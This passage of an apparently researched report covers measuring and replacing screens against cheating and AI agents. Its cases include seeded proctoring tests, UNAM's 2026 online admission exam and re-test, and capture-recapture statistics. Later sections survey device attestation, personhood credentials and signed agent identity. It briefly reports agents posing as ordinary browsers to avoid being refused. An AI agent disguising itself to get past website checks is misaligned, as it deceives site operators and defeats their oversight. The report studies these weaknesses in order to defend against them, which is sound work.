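The exam-security company Caveon runs seeded tests with people. Its undercover candidates book a real sitting at the request of the organisation that runs the exam, check in like everyone else, and then break rules according to a script. Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (March 2026) covers more than 100 sittings of US professional exams. The candidates completed over 90% of the scripted violations undetected. When proctors did notice something, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue.

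| | In a test centre | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 97% got notes or other banned material through check-in, and all who brought such material used it | 91% kept notes within reach and used them unnoticed |
| Phones | 52% brought one in; of those, 85% photographed questions and 18% were caught, always afterwards | Just over half used one; of those, 96% took photographs undetected |
| Other people | Not reported | 60% finished the exam with someone else in the room |
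| Absences | Not reported | 31% left the camera's view and returned unchallenged |

About 44% of undercover candidates at test centres photographed questions (from multiplying the test-centre figures for phones), compared with roughly half of those at home. Test centres were therefore only slightly better at preventing question theft, which supports Krinsky's warning that the LSAT's return to them is not a panacea. They still offer much better protection against AI agents.

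Caveon's test involved no AI agents, and the violations were simple, such as using notes or a phone. In *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release*, Kim lists AI tools on a second device among the things proctors can't see at all. Caveon's result makes it more plausible that proctoring was weak before agents arrived, and proctors who miss a visible phone are unlikely to do better with something they can't see.

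Caveon has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its press release recommends the company's own monitoring system but gives no results from testing that system in the same way. The data are also older than the release suggests, since Kim says Caveon presented these figures at a conference in 2024. The organisations that asked for a test may not be typical. The undercover candidates recorded whether a proctor reacted, so a proctor who marked a session for later review without telling the candidate might have been counted as missing the violation.

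Caveon doesn't publish the number of violations attempted, so nobody else can calculate how precise the 90% figure is. Foster's *When the Secret Shopper Sits for the Exam* gives counts for one remote exam, in which the proctor noticed two of nine violations. That is 22%, but with only nine attempts the true rate could be from about 6% to 55%, even if the attempts were independent.

### What a small test can establish

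That range is a 95% confidence interval. If many testers calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For x detections in n cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, one good formula for small samples (the Wilson interval) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Reading's four detections in 63, this gives a detection rate of 2.5% to 15.2%. Even at the top of that range, the markers would miss about 85% of AI submissions.

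The formula assumes that the 63 results are independent, but they came from only five exams, and one alert marker could have flagged several. If results within an exam had a correlation of 0.1, 63 submissions in groups of about 13 would provide only as much information as about 29 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 21%. The conclusion would still hold, because even 21% is a very poor detection rate.

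When a screen catches nothing, a simpler calculation is enough. If the true detection rate is d, the chance of no detections in n independent cases is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for d gives approximately

highest plausible detection rate = 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. With no detections in 30 trials, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 10%, since a screen that catches 10% of violations would miss 30 in a row about 4% of the time. The exact limit is 9.5%. The rule also applies when a check catches everything, so a liveness check that catches all 100 fakes could still have a miss rate of up to about 3%, the limit given earlier.

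The seeded test at Reading can't show whether AI essays are harder to spot than AI short answers. Markers flagged four of the 46 sets of short answers, or 9%, and none of the 17 essays. By the rule of three, though, the detection rate for essays could be as high as about 18%.

Thirty cases are enough to show that a screen hardly works, but measuring its detection rate precisely takes many more. When the true rate is near 50%, about 100 cases give a margin of error of ten percentage points either way, and nearly 400 give a margin of five.

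The precision of the catch rate matters if the institution wants to estimate how much cheating it has. Suppose a screen catches 9 of 30 seeded violations, flags 3% of all real sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of honest ones. The earlier formula, v = (f − a) ÷ (d − a), then estimates that 8.5% of sessions are violations. But the confidence interval for the catch rate is 17% to 48%, so the share of violations could be from about 5% to 15%. That range is still far more useful than the 3% flag rate alone.

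### Where seeded tests mislead

Real cheats may not behave like the test cases. Scarfe and colleagues think their 6% detection rate overstates how well markers would catch real students, who could edit the answers first. This is probably right for careful students, but careless ones might leave in the reference lists that the researchers removed. The miss rate is therefore a minimum only for cheats who take at least as much care as the tester did.

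Invented cases can also reflect the tester's own assumptions. In *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, Cho (2026) used scripted characters to test a chatbot that questions physics students. The hosting platform's integrity review rated every simulated cheater as honest, which is a good reason to test such features before relying on them. But Cho wrote both the characters and the scoring rules, and acknowledges that this makes the evidence circular. The result shows that the review can fail, but not how often it would fail with real students.

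Covert tests also deceive the staff. Reading's markers had not consented, though they were supportive when the researchers explained the study afterwards. Staff may be less forgiving if managers use the results to discipline individuals, so it seems better to report only totals. An institution could announce that seeded tests will happen sometime during the year. This is more honest, but it may make staff more alert and raise the detection rate.

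Publishing the results of seeded tests could help cheats choose a method. GAO's public report leaves out TSA's detection rates because they are classified. That protects the checkpoints, but the public has no way to judge how well they work. For most screens, a reasonable compromise is to publish the overall detection rate, the number of cases and the general type of violation, and to give the details of what got through only to the people who can fix the screen.

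An organization that finds a weakness through covert tests may not fix it. TSA's inspectors submitted nine weaknesses found in covert tests to a new process for resolving them, but TSA had formally resolved none by September 2018. In some cases, TSA had taken up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

### When to test again

Under the ECB's framework, tests are normally three years apart, mainly because they are expensive. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* notes that EU law requires certain financial firms to test at least that often.

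Three years between tests is too long for a screen that has to tell people from AI. On that schedule, Reading's 2023 result would not have been rechecked until summer 2026, by which time agents could log in to a learning platform and take a whole quiz. A university would do better to run a small test of about 30 cases each term and a larger one every year. A survey company or a bank, whose screens run every day, might test monthly. With 30 cases per test, only a drop in the detection rate of about 25 percentage points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but testers can combine the results of several small tests if neither the screen nor the agents have changed much.

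Auditors should run a seeded test immediately when a much more capable agent becomes available, when someone discovers by other means a violation that the screen passed, or when the flag rate falls without explanation.

Any change to the screen itself, including an update by the vendor, is also a reason to rerun the seeded tests. In an early version of Cho's chatbot, a scripted student who pasted in answers scored 1 out of 6 when one AI model ran the questioning, but 4 out of 6 plus a bonus point when another model ran it with the same instructions.

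When the detection rate falls, repeating some cases from the previous test can help explain why. If the screen still catches the old cases but misses the new ones, the agents have probably improved. If it now misses both, something has probably gone wrong with the screen.

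## Auditing with re-tests and outcome data

The made-up violations in a seeded test may not resemble real ones, so an institution also needs to know how many of the people it has let through broke the rules. It can give some of them a second, stronger check (a re-test) or look for signs of cheating in later results, such as exam scores. The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) did both in the summer of 2026, in a hurry and on a huge scale.

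### UNAM's exam goes online

Most applicants from outside UNAM's own high schools compete for a place by taking a 120-question multiple-choice exam. Until 2025 they took it in person, after staff checked them with metal detectors and kept out bags and electronics. Observatorio de Políticas Educativas' *Dossier Proceso de Admisión a la UNAM, 2026* (2026), a collection of essays by UNAM education researchers, describes how cameras, a locked browser and AI alerts replaced these in-person checks.

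UNAM had tried the online format in 2025 on the entrance exam for its high schools, with AI tools to prevent fraud, according to El Cronista's *Cuándo y cómo consultar los resultados del examen de ingreso UNAM* (2025). The number of correct answers rose by 10%, which UNAM called the biggest improvement in recent years in a statement quoted in El Cronista's *La UNAM cambia para siempre en su nuevo ciclo escolar* (2025). The applicants may have been better prepared, but scores would also rise if the new format made cheating easier, so it would have been worth re-testing a few hundred applicants before using the format again.

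UNAM extended its at-home admission exam to on-campus degrees in 2026, as El Cronista's *Atención universitarios abren las inscripciones a las carreras* reported. Candidates took the exam in May and June. An AI system flagged anything suspicious to a supervisor employed by the contractor, Territorium Life. Each supervisor was responsible for 150 candidates and passed serious cases to a panel of UNAM staff, who made the final decision. Tec de Monterrey's *Online Admission Exams*, an opinion piece by the writer Andrés García Barrios, reports that UNAM annulled roughly 3,200 of nearly 159,000 exams, or about 2%.

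On its own, that 2% could have meant that few candidates cheated or that most cheats weren't caught. The scores suggested the second. UNAM published them on 16 July, and people on social media soon noticed that they looked very different from those of earlier years.

| | In person, 2021–25 | Online, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 120 | 55–56 | 71 |
| Standard deviation | About 19 | 25 |
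| Candidates with 100 or more | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| Candidates with 110 or more | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The averages and standard deviations come from *Innocent Until Proven Improbable* (Samantha H., 2026), a Stanford student project that used the published scores. The shares of high scorers come from a commission of experts that UNAM's rector, Leonardo Lomelí, set up to investigate. On 27 July, the university's official gazette, Gaceta UNAM (2026), announced that enrolment would stop until the commission had made its recommendations.

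### A second exam for 58,000 people

The commission recommended an in-person "control exam", whose results would decide who got in. UNAM invited everyone it had already selected and everyone whose online score would have been enough for their chosen programme in at least one year since 2021, about 58,000 people in total. Gaceta UNAM's *Recomendación de la Comisión Técnica* (2026) stressed that the invitation did not imply wrongdoing by any particular candidate. Lomelí apologised to those who had earned their places fairly and would now have to sit the exam again, according to Times Higher Education's *Mexican university suspends admissions after cheating scandal* (2026).

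UNAM ended its contract with Territorium Life early, on 6 August. According to Gaceta UNAM, the university held the control exam from 12 to 19 August in Mexico City, León, Oaxaca and Tijuana. Candidates worked on computers without an internet connection while human proctors watched. About 37% of those invited did not turn up.

Toribio (2026), in *Examen presencial de la UNAM tumba calificaciones perfectas*, an analysis for the newspaper Excélsior, compared the online and in-person results of 36,719 candidates and found a median fall of 30 correct answers. Of the 6,029 who had scored 110 or more online, only 90 did so again. El Imparcial's *Solo 90 de 6 mil 29 aspirantes de la UNAM* (2026) gives the same count. Al Calor Político's *Caen hasta 45 aciertos puntajes de la UNAM al repetir examen* (2026) adds that 95.4% of the candidates did worse in person and that 51% lost at least 30 correct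 answers. Its figures for the top band are different, 1,904 online and 20 in person, perhaps because they cover a narrower group, but on either count fewer than 2% stayed in that band.

Al Calor Político also lists what look like average scores for individual degrees, such as 105 online and 65 in person for law. These are probably the minimum scores for admission, since its in-person figure for medicine, 92, matches the new minimum given by Mendoza (2026) in *Facultad de Medicina UNAM*. They show how much the minimum dropped, but not how much a typical applicant's score did.

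UNAM admitted 20,923 people through the control exam, 1,039 fewer than planned (Toribio, 2026, *Examen presencial de la UNAM desploma puntajes*). It later offered places on less popular programmes to 1,743 candidates who had missed out.

### What the final report found

The commission delivered its final report in early September, and Gaceta UNAM summarised it on 7 September. The commission wanted a single office to run the whole admissions process, from writing the questions to releasing the results, with advice from a permanent technical committee. It also wanted a larger bank of properly tested questions. For now, it considered an in-person exam on computers the most secure format. Lomelí accepted that the university had made mistakes and said future entrance exams would be in person, at several sites, on electronic devices loaded with the exam in advance.

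*UNAM puso su examen de ingreso bajo vigilancia de la IA* (Toribio, 2026), which cites the final report, says that UNAM set no measure of effectiveness when it hired Territorium Life. This may be the most useful finding for other institutions, but the gazette's summary omits it. UNAM could count annulled exams, but it had no target for the share of cheats the system should catch and no plan for finding out what it caught. The admissions office had also not consulted the university's own computing specialists.

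Territorium Life defended its system by telling the university that the service needed "academic security" as well as technology, according to Times Higher Education. That is fair if people had bought the questions in advance, because a camera can't detect that. But a contract stating a detection rate and the kinds of cheating it covered would have made clear beforehand who was responsible for what.

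### How much of the fall was cheating

A fall of 30 correct answers looks like proof of mass cheating, but several innocent explanations could account for part of it. One is regression to the mean. Anyone picked for a very high score has probably had some good luck, and will tend to score lower next time. If the two exams are equally hard and taken under the same conditions, then

expected second score = m + r(x − m)

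where x is the first score, m is the average for all candidates and r is the correlation between the two exams.

Regression to the mean explains a few points of the fall at most. Luck on 120 questions gives a typical candidate an error of about 5.5 points, and scores in ordinary years had a standard deviation of about 19, which suggests a correlation of around 0.9 between two sittings. Since the average was 71, someone who scored 115 online should score about 111 the second time. Roughly half of the top band should stay there, but only 1.5% did. Even if the correlation were 0.5, which would make the exam a very poor way to choose students, the expected score would be 93.

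The no-shows are harder to interpret. García Barrios suspects that the prospect of supervision scared off some cheats, but notes that the second exam took more effort and that many applicants may already have had places elsewhere. If cheats stayed away, the fall among those who came understates the problem. However, top scorers seem to have attended at a higher rate than candidates overall. About 5.5% of candidates had scored 110 or more, or between 7,600 and 8,700 people, depending on which count of completed exams is right. So between 69% and 79% of them came back, compared with 63% of everyone invited. This doesn't show that they were honest, because they had the most to lose by staying at home.

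Different conditions probably explain a substantial part of the fall. Candidates sat the second exam about two months after the first, when many had presumably stopped revising, and some had to travel to another city. The questions may also have been harder. The minimum scores for medicine allow a rough check. García Barrios gives the minimum as 111 in previous years, when everyone sat the exam in person. It was 117 in the online exam and then 92 in the control exam. If online cheating alone explained the fall, the minimum should have returned to about 111.

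Something else must therefore have lowered it by about another 19 points. The control exam may have been harder, or strong candidates may have gone elsewhere. Leaked questions may also have been inflating the in-person scores for years, in which case 111 was already too high. One degree is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the whole 30-point fall as a measure of cheating.

The control exam also can't show how people cheated, because a supervised exam with new questions would lower the score of a candidate who had used a phone, memorised leaked answers or paid someone else to sit the original exam. Raúl Rojas, an AI specialist quoted by Times Higher Education, thinks leaked answers sold online may have contributed. Al Calor Político reports that police have arrested two people accused of charging applicants to impersonate them or answer the questions for them.

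Leaked questions would also help explain why the monitoring caught so little. A candidate who learned the answers beforehand can sit alone in silence and look only at the screen. Samantha H. found 124 scores of exactly zero in 2026, when no earlier year had more than one. García Barrios reports a suspicion that some people registered only to collect questions, since different groups took the exam on different dates. Technical problems could also have caused some of the zeros.

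Nobody knows how much of this involved AI. UNAM accepts that candidates used AI tools, but its records don't track this separately, so it can't say how many exams it annulled because of AI use (*UNAM admite posible uso de IA en examen de admisión*, Toribio, 2026). It knows even less about the candidates it didn't catch. The reported explanations all involve people who had help, rather than an agent that took the exam by itself. UNAM's experience is therefore strong evidence that remote monitoring can fail on a very large scale, but weak evidence about AI agents.

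### Re-testing a random sample

UNAM had to re-test tens of thousands of people because it was deciding whom to admit. An institution that only wants to know how well its screen works can re-test far fewer, if it picks them at random from everyone who passed.

Suppose a university re-tests 400 students whose remote exams raised no flags, and 28 of them fail to show the knowledge that their first result implied. That is 7%. The usual 95% interval is

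p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.07 and n = 400, this gives about 4.5% to 9.5% (the Wilson interval is 4.9% to 9.9%). Precision depends almost entirely on sample size, so 400 students are about as informative for an exam with 150,000 candidates as for one with 10,000.

The university can now estimate the screen's detection rate, which it could not do from the flags alone. If 10,000 students passed the screen, about 700 of them probably cheated. If the screen also correctly flagged 300 others, there were about 1,000 violations in all and the detection rate was 30%. Using the ends of the interval instead of the 7% gives a detection rate between 24% and 40%.

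The main advantage of a re-test over a seeded test is that it finds real violations, so the university doesn't have to guess how students cheat or keep its test cases up to date. But the re-test has to be much better than the original screen, and it usually costs more per person.

UNAM's sample contained only people with high scores, so it can't show how many candidates cheated and still did badly. Re-testing 400 people before publishing the results would also have been much cheaper. A change as large as the one UNAM found would have been obvious in a sample of that size, and nobody would yet have been told they had a place.

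No-shows can make the failure rate more uncertain than a small sample does. Suppose a university invites 400 students to a re-test, 252 attend (the same 63% as at UNAM) and 18 of those fail. The failure rate among those who came is still 7%. But the true rate for all 400 is 4.5% if none of the 148 absentees would have failed, and 41.5% if all of them would have. Inviting more people doesn't narrow that range. The university has to get nearly everyone to attend, for example by holding back results until they do, and should always report the absentees separately.

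Candidates should know about random re-tests in advance. UNAM's commission pointed out that the official call for applications sets the rules and is the only document every applicant sees beforehand. Saying there that anyone may have to sit a second exam would make random re-tests fairer and might also deter some cheats.

### Correcting for mistakes in the re-test

Some honest students will fail a re-test because they were nervous or had forgotten the material. Some cheats will pass because they have studied since. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which turned flag rates into estimates of cheating earlier, corrects for both kinds of mistake:

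true share = (share who fail − honest failure rate) ÷ (cheats' failure rate − honest failure rate)

Suppose the re-test fails 80% of cheats and 3% of honest students. The 7% then becomes (0.07 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or 5.2%, and the interval runs from about 1.9% to 8.4%. This interval is too narrow if the 80% and 3% are also estimates.

The estimate depends heavily on the honest failure rate, because most people who take the re-test are honest. If that rate were 7% instead of 3%, the estimate would drop to zero, because the university should expect that many failures from honest students alone. A negative estimate probably means that the assumed honest failure rate is too high or that the sample was unlucky.

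It also shows why nobody should be punished only for failing a re-test. Under the same assumptions, about 11 of the 28 students who failed were honest. The university can use the total to judge its screen, but it would need other evidence before accusing any of the 28.

To measure how often honest students fail the re-test, the university could give it to a comparison group who took the first exam under close supervision. Their scores will fall for innocent reasons, such as forgetting, nerves and harder questions, so any further fall among the remote students needs another explanation. Repeating some questions in both exams would help too, although people who have seen those questions leaked would also do well on them.

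UNAM had no comparison group, so only a rough calculation is possible. If a loss of 30 or more correct answers counts as a failure, the failure rate was 51%. If honest candidates lost 19 points on average, as the Medicine figures might suggest, chance variation across the two exams would make about 8% of them fail. If we raise that to a generous 20% to allow for bad days, and assume that every cheat lost at least 30, the formula puts the share of cheats at (0.51 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 39%.

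On those assumptions, about two in five of the candidates who came back had a seriously inflated online score. The share is higher if some cheats lost fewer than 30 points. But if the control exam was so hard that half the honest candidates lost 30 points, the share falls almost to zero. An exam that hard seems unlikely, though a comparison group of a few hundred people would have settled the question.

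### Watching scores and later results

Outsiders first noticed signs of trouble at UNAM when they compared the new scores with the old ones. In the Observatorio's collection, Jonathan Girón Palau credits the university's open-data policy for this. The university published little about how its monitoring worked, and nobody outside knew what triggered an alert. Gabriela Arévalo Guízar argues in the same collection that the university should have checked the statistical trends before it released the results.

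That check would have been simple. For each possible score, take the share of candidates who got it this year and the share who got it in earlier years. Then

distance = half the sum of the differences, ignoring signs

This is called the total variation distance. It is the smallest share of this year's candidates whose scores would have to change for the two distributions to match. When Samantha H. compared pairs of years from 2021 to 2025, the distance was always between 0.02 and 0.044. It was 0.29 between 2026 and the earlier years combined.

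Samantha H. checked whether the change in scores from one year to the next was larger than the usual differences between years. This is better than an ordinary significance test, which would be of little use here because, with about 138,000 scores, even a trivial change is statistically significant.

A distance of 0.29 means that at least 29% of the candidates, about 40,000 people, did not follow the old pattern. If all of them cheated, the 3,200 annulled exams amount to a detection rate of about 7%, or about 14% if only half did. Both figures assume that every annulment was justified. But Samantha H. notes that easier questions or the online format could have changed the pattern too, and that it's impossible to separate these effects from cheating using the scores alone.

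She also tested whether the applicants were simply better than in earlier years. The average candidate would have needed to know about 52 of the answers without guessing, compared with 32 in earlier years, and even then her model fitted the scores badly. Very low scores had also become more common, which one would not expect from a stronger group or an easier exam. This argument is a little weaker than it looks, because the low scores could have come from people who registered only to see the questions, while everyone else found the exam easier.

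Comparing whole score distributions detects cheating only when it is widespread. If 1% of UNAM's candidates had cheated, or about 1,400 people competing for 22,000 places, the distance between distributions could have risen by at most 0.01, well within the normal range. Comparing the number of top scores is much more sensitive. About 1,200 candidates score 110 or more in an ordinary year, so that number would more than double if all 1,400 cheats reached that level.

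If cheating grows a little every year, each year's results will look much like the last, so an institution should keep comparing with a fixed period whose results it had good reason to trust. It can also compare groups within the same exam. If candidates in later sittings do better than those in earlier ones, for instance, someone may have passed on the questions.

Outcome data takes longer to collect but is harder to fake. A university can check whether entrance scores still predict grades in supervised first-year exams. Galdin and Silbert ran a similar check on job applications and found that a well-tailored cover letter no longer predicted a five-star rating for the job. But the university has first-year grades only for the students it admitted. If most of them have similar entrance scores, the link between scores and grades will look weak even when nobody has cheated.

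### Estimating what two screens both missed

An institution that already runs two screens may be able to estimate how many violations got past both without a re-test. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose screen A catches 60 cheats and screen B catches 50, and 20 of them are the same people. Screen A therefore caught 20 of the 50 that B found, or 40%. If A is just as good at catching all the other cheats, its 60 catches are 40% of the total, which must be 150. In general,

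total violations = (A's catches × B's catches) ÷ catches in common

The two screens found 90 different people between them, so about 60 escaped both.

The method works only if the screens' misses are independent, meaning that a cheat who gets past A is no more likely than any other cheat to get past B. This is often untrue. For example, there might be 100 careless cheats, whom each screen catches 80% of the time, and 100 skilled ones, whom each catches 10% of the time. Even if the screens work independently within each group, they will catch about 90 people each, with 65 in common. The formula then gives a total of 125 cheats instead of 200, so the institution would think that 10 had escaped when 85 had.

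AI agents could make this much worse. If neither screen can detect a certain agent, its users appear on neither list, and the estimate stays the same however many there are. When the same cheats tend to escape both screens, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

False flags make the estimate too high. If each screen also flags 30 honest people, with no overlap between the two groups, the first example becomes 90 × 80 ÷ 20, or 360 violations instead of 150. Someone therefore has to investigate the flags and remove the false ones before using the formula.

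The formula can also give a meaningless estimate when the two screens look for different things. In the survey by Rilla and colleagues, which had roughly 1,000 participants, a hidden trap caught 16 and a bot detector gave about 27 a suspicious score, but only two people were on both lists. The formula would give 216 violations, but that number means very little because the screens were probably measuring different things. The estimate is also very sensitive to such a small overlap. It would have been about 144 with one more person on both lists, and about 432 with one fewer.

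Independence matters less when one of the screens is very thorough. If a re-test catches nearly every cheat, the share of those cheats that the first screen had already flagged is a good estimate of the first screen's detection rate, even if the two screens are related. But the re-test has to include people whom the first screen flagged. UNAM did not invite candidates to its control exam if it had annulled their original exams. It let them see the evidence against them, but it never found out how many could have earned the same score under supervision. Testing a few hundred of them would have let UNAM estimate how often its annulments were wrong.

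## What can replace a failed screen

UNAM responded to its failed remote exam by bringing candidates back to test in person. An institution can also ask visitors for a certified device or a credential, ask AI agents to identify themselves, or attach a fee or other burden to every attempt. None of these options directly checks who did the work.

| Property | Who vouches for it | Who checks it | What a pass shows |
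|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence | Staff at a test centre, branch or oral exam | The same staff | This person was here at this time |
| Certified device | The device's manufacturer | The website | The device is genuine and runs approved software |
| Personhood credential | A government or company that enrols people | The website | An enrolled person's credential is behind the visit |
| Declared agency | The agent's operator | The website | Someone with the operator's key signed the request |
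| Cost | A payment service, or a company where the visitor has an account | The website | The visitor has paid, or is still under a limit |

### Physical presence

At a test centre, staff check the candidate against an identity document, provide the computer and watch the exam. The main gain from the ACCA and LSAT decisions is that an agent has no exam session to log in to. A candidate who passes could still have bought the questions beforehand. Similarly, a bank clerk who sees an applicant in a branch can't be fooled by injected video, but can't tell who will use the account later.

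In an oral exam, the examiner asks a student to explain submitted work and follows up on the answers. This shows what the student understands, though not who wrote the essay. Questioning 600 students for fifteen minutes each takes 150 hours, but questioning a random tenth of them takes 15. A student who hands in 20 generated essays, each with a one-in-ten chance of an oral exam, has an 88% chance of facing at least one.

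Having people appear in person can also establish that they are distinct without establishing who they are. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) discusses "pseudonym parties", where people gather at the same time and each receives one anonymous credential. Attendees don't need a passport, because the check relies on the fact that nobody can be at two gatherings at once.

Checks can fail unnoticed in person just as they can online. Caveon's undercover candidates got notes and phones through test centres, and the centres' own records would have shown nothing unusual.

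### Certified devices

With device attestation, a manufacturer builds secret keys into its hardware and uses them to confirm what software a device is running. Apple has offered a version called Private Access Tokens since 2022. Once Apple has vouched for the device, an issuer supplies a limited batch of one-time tokens. The browser gives one to a website, which checks the issuer's signature and can let the visitor skip a CAPTCHA. The website can't use the tokens to link one visit to another.

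A token doesn't show that a person is using the device. An agent on an ordinary laptop is using genuine hardware, so its visits would look the same as its owner's, with no sign that the check had failed. The limited batch of tokens does restrict how much any one device can do.

Mozilla (2026) objects that attestation lets manufacturers decide which software people may use on the web. A more sweeping proposal, which Google abandoned in 2023, would have let websites accept only approved browsers, making it almost impossible to launch a new one. Mozilla has an obvious interest because it makes the Firefox browser, but it also concedes that Apple's tokens protect privacy and have shown that rate limits work.

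### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that shows a website that its holder is a person, without revealing anything else about them. An issuer, such as a tax authority, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder has a different pseudonym at each website. A website can therefore limit each person to one account or make a ban last, but it can't trace the holder elsewhere, even with the issuer's help. The scheme relies on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography.

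A blind signature, which David Chaum invented for payments, lets an issuer vouch for a token without being able to recognise it later. In a simplified version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N.

1. The user picks a random token m and a random blinding number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ.
2. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r.
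3. The user divides by r, leaving mᵈ, which is the issuer's signature on m.
4. A website raises the signature to the power e and checks that it gets m.

In an example with far smaller numbers than real systems use, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the token is 5 and the blinding number is 2. The user sends the issuer 7, gets back 28 and divides by 2 to get 14. The website checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website sees only 5 and 14. With a different blinding number, another token would also have become 7, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed.

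*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using such tokens with the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. The wallet would prove to an issuer that it holds state identity data, without revealing the user's name. The issuer would blind-sign a fixed number of tokens for a set period, and the browser would use one per session at each participating website. If a website accepted three issuers that each allowed 20 tokens, one person could appear there as up to 60 visitors, which would be acceptable for reading news but not for voting. Current wallets would not enforce even that limit, because they let a user have several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym would get its own allowance.

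World, a company associated with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, already issues a credential called World ID after scanning a person's irises and checking that they haven't enrolled before. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports 17.9 million sign-ups, about 1.1 million of them in North America. A North American website that required a World ID would therefore turn away more than 99% of the population. Tinder is bringing a trial from Japan to the United States so that users can show that a real person is behind a profile. Biometric Update reports that World has also introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act for verified humans. Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026) reports that World launched tools for banks in October.

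These figures count people who enrolled. They can't show how many credentials somebody else now uses.

### Selling and lending credentials

Porcelli deliberately allows people to lend their tokens to a program, and a website couldn't distinguish a lent token from a rented one. A survey-taker could prove that they are human and then let an agent answer the questions. The credential would stop them from opening 50 accounts, but it wouldn't show whether they or an agent filled in the survey.

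The best evidence on rented credentials comes from Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person one account. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so that hardly anyone could maintain more than one account. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, found that bots failed to create fake accounts between August 2019 and May 2022. But by then, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and received about 48% of the rewards. Many were paying real people to pass the test and hand over control of their accounts. The rewards were between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work.

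Idena had tried to prevent people from selling their accounts by locking 20% of each account's earnings in a deposit. The original owner could withdraw the deposit at any time, which closed the account, so a buyer could lose it immediately. This discouraged outright sales, but not paying someone regularly to keep taking the test.

Idena worked as a screen against bots. Suspicious patterns in the transactions between accounts revealed the problem, which didn't show up in the network's count of verified humans. Two of the three researchers held Idena's tokens and one had founded the network. Their account is more believable because they had good reason to play down the failure.

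One option is to check the holder again when the credential is used. According to *BioBind* (2026), World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. It also has a draft design, still in beta at the end of October, that matches the face on a cloud server and ties the result to the credential and the website's request. The cloud design should stop a buyer who has only the credential, but not one whose seller will show their face whenever asked. The cloud server would also see the raw images.

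The price of renting a person matters too. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid jobs, including getting around authentication, at a median of $25. Renting a credential at that price to earn $1.50 from a survey would lose money. But the 52 responses that would have reversed the most secure lead in Westwood's seven polls would cost $1,300, which a political operative could afford. The price is only a rough guide, and it isn't clear how much of this demand comes from agents. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) found that 71 listings on one such site, RentAHuman, carried an agent or bot label, but they came from only 19 names and nobody had verified the labels.

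### Agents that identify themselves

An institution can ask agents to say what they are instead of trying to prove that a visitor is human. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out a draft standard for this. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, and Major works for Google.

The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes that address. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to serve, limit or block the agent. It can also recognise the same operator next time, which it can't do reliably from a name that anyone could copy.

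A valid signature shows only that someone with the operator's key signed the message, not who the operator is, whether the agent is harmless or whether its user had permission to send it. An operator with a bad reputation can start again at a new address. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that simple scripts can use an agent's signed identity too. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a programme that fills some of these gaps by admitting only agents that follow its policy.

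*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 30 leading agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests at the end of 2025. Another six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. The index relies on public documentation, so some agents may have behaved differently in practice.

Operators also have a reason not to declare their agents. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites with a client, changing only the name it gave. 21% of sites refused the client when it called itself ChatGPT's page-fetcher but served it when it called itself Chrome. Only 5.7% refused it when it posed as an unknown bot, so a program was refused less often if it hid that it was AI.

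Proof of identity seems to help. One test compared an imitation of Anthropic's page-fetcher with the real one, whose network address websites can verify. The real one received 77% of the pages that websites had refused to give the imitation. The test used addresses rather than signatures, but it suggests that many sites refuse requests more because they can't verify the sender than because the sender is an AI.

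Declared agency fails as a screen against cheats, and it gives no warning that it has failed. A university could block every signed agent from its learning platform and see blocked visits rise, while unsigned agents kept taking quizzes as ordinary students. Signatures help an institution decide which honest agents to admit, but it still needs another check for all other visitors.

### Fees, deposits and quotas

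A fee applies to every attempt, whether or not the institution can tell who is cheating. It can replace some of the effort that once limited submissions, but a fee high enough to stop a spammer may also stop a student or a researcher in a poor country.

A deposit costs honest people less because they normally get it back. Suppose a survey company takes a deposit and keeps it if it catches a violation. The cheat's average profit is

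(miss rate × reward) − cost of the attempt − (detection rate × deposit)

Suppose a survey pays $1.50 and an agent costs five cents to run. If a screen catches 31% of cheats, a deposit of about $3.20 makes cheating unprofitable. If the screen also wrongly flags 1% of honest people, they forfeit an average of three cents per survey. If it catches only 2% of cheats and still flags 1% of honest people, the deposit has to be $71, and honest people lose an average of 71 cents, nearly half their pay. A deposit is therefore a practical way to strengthen a weak screen only if the screen still catches a substantial share of cheats.

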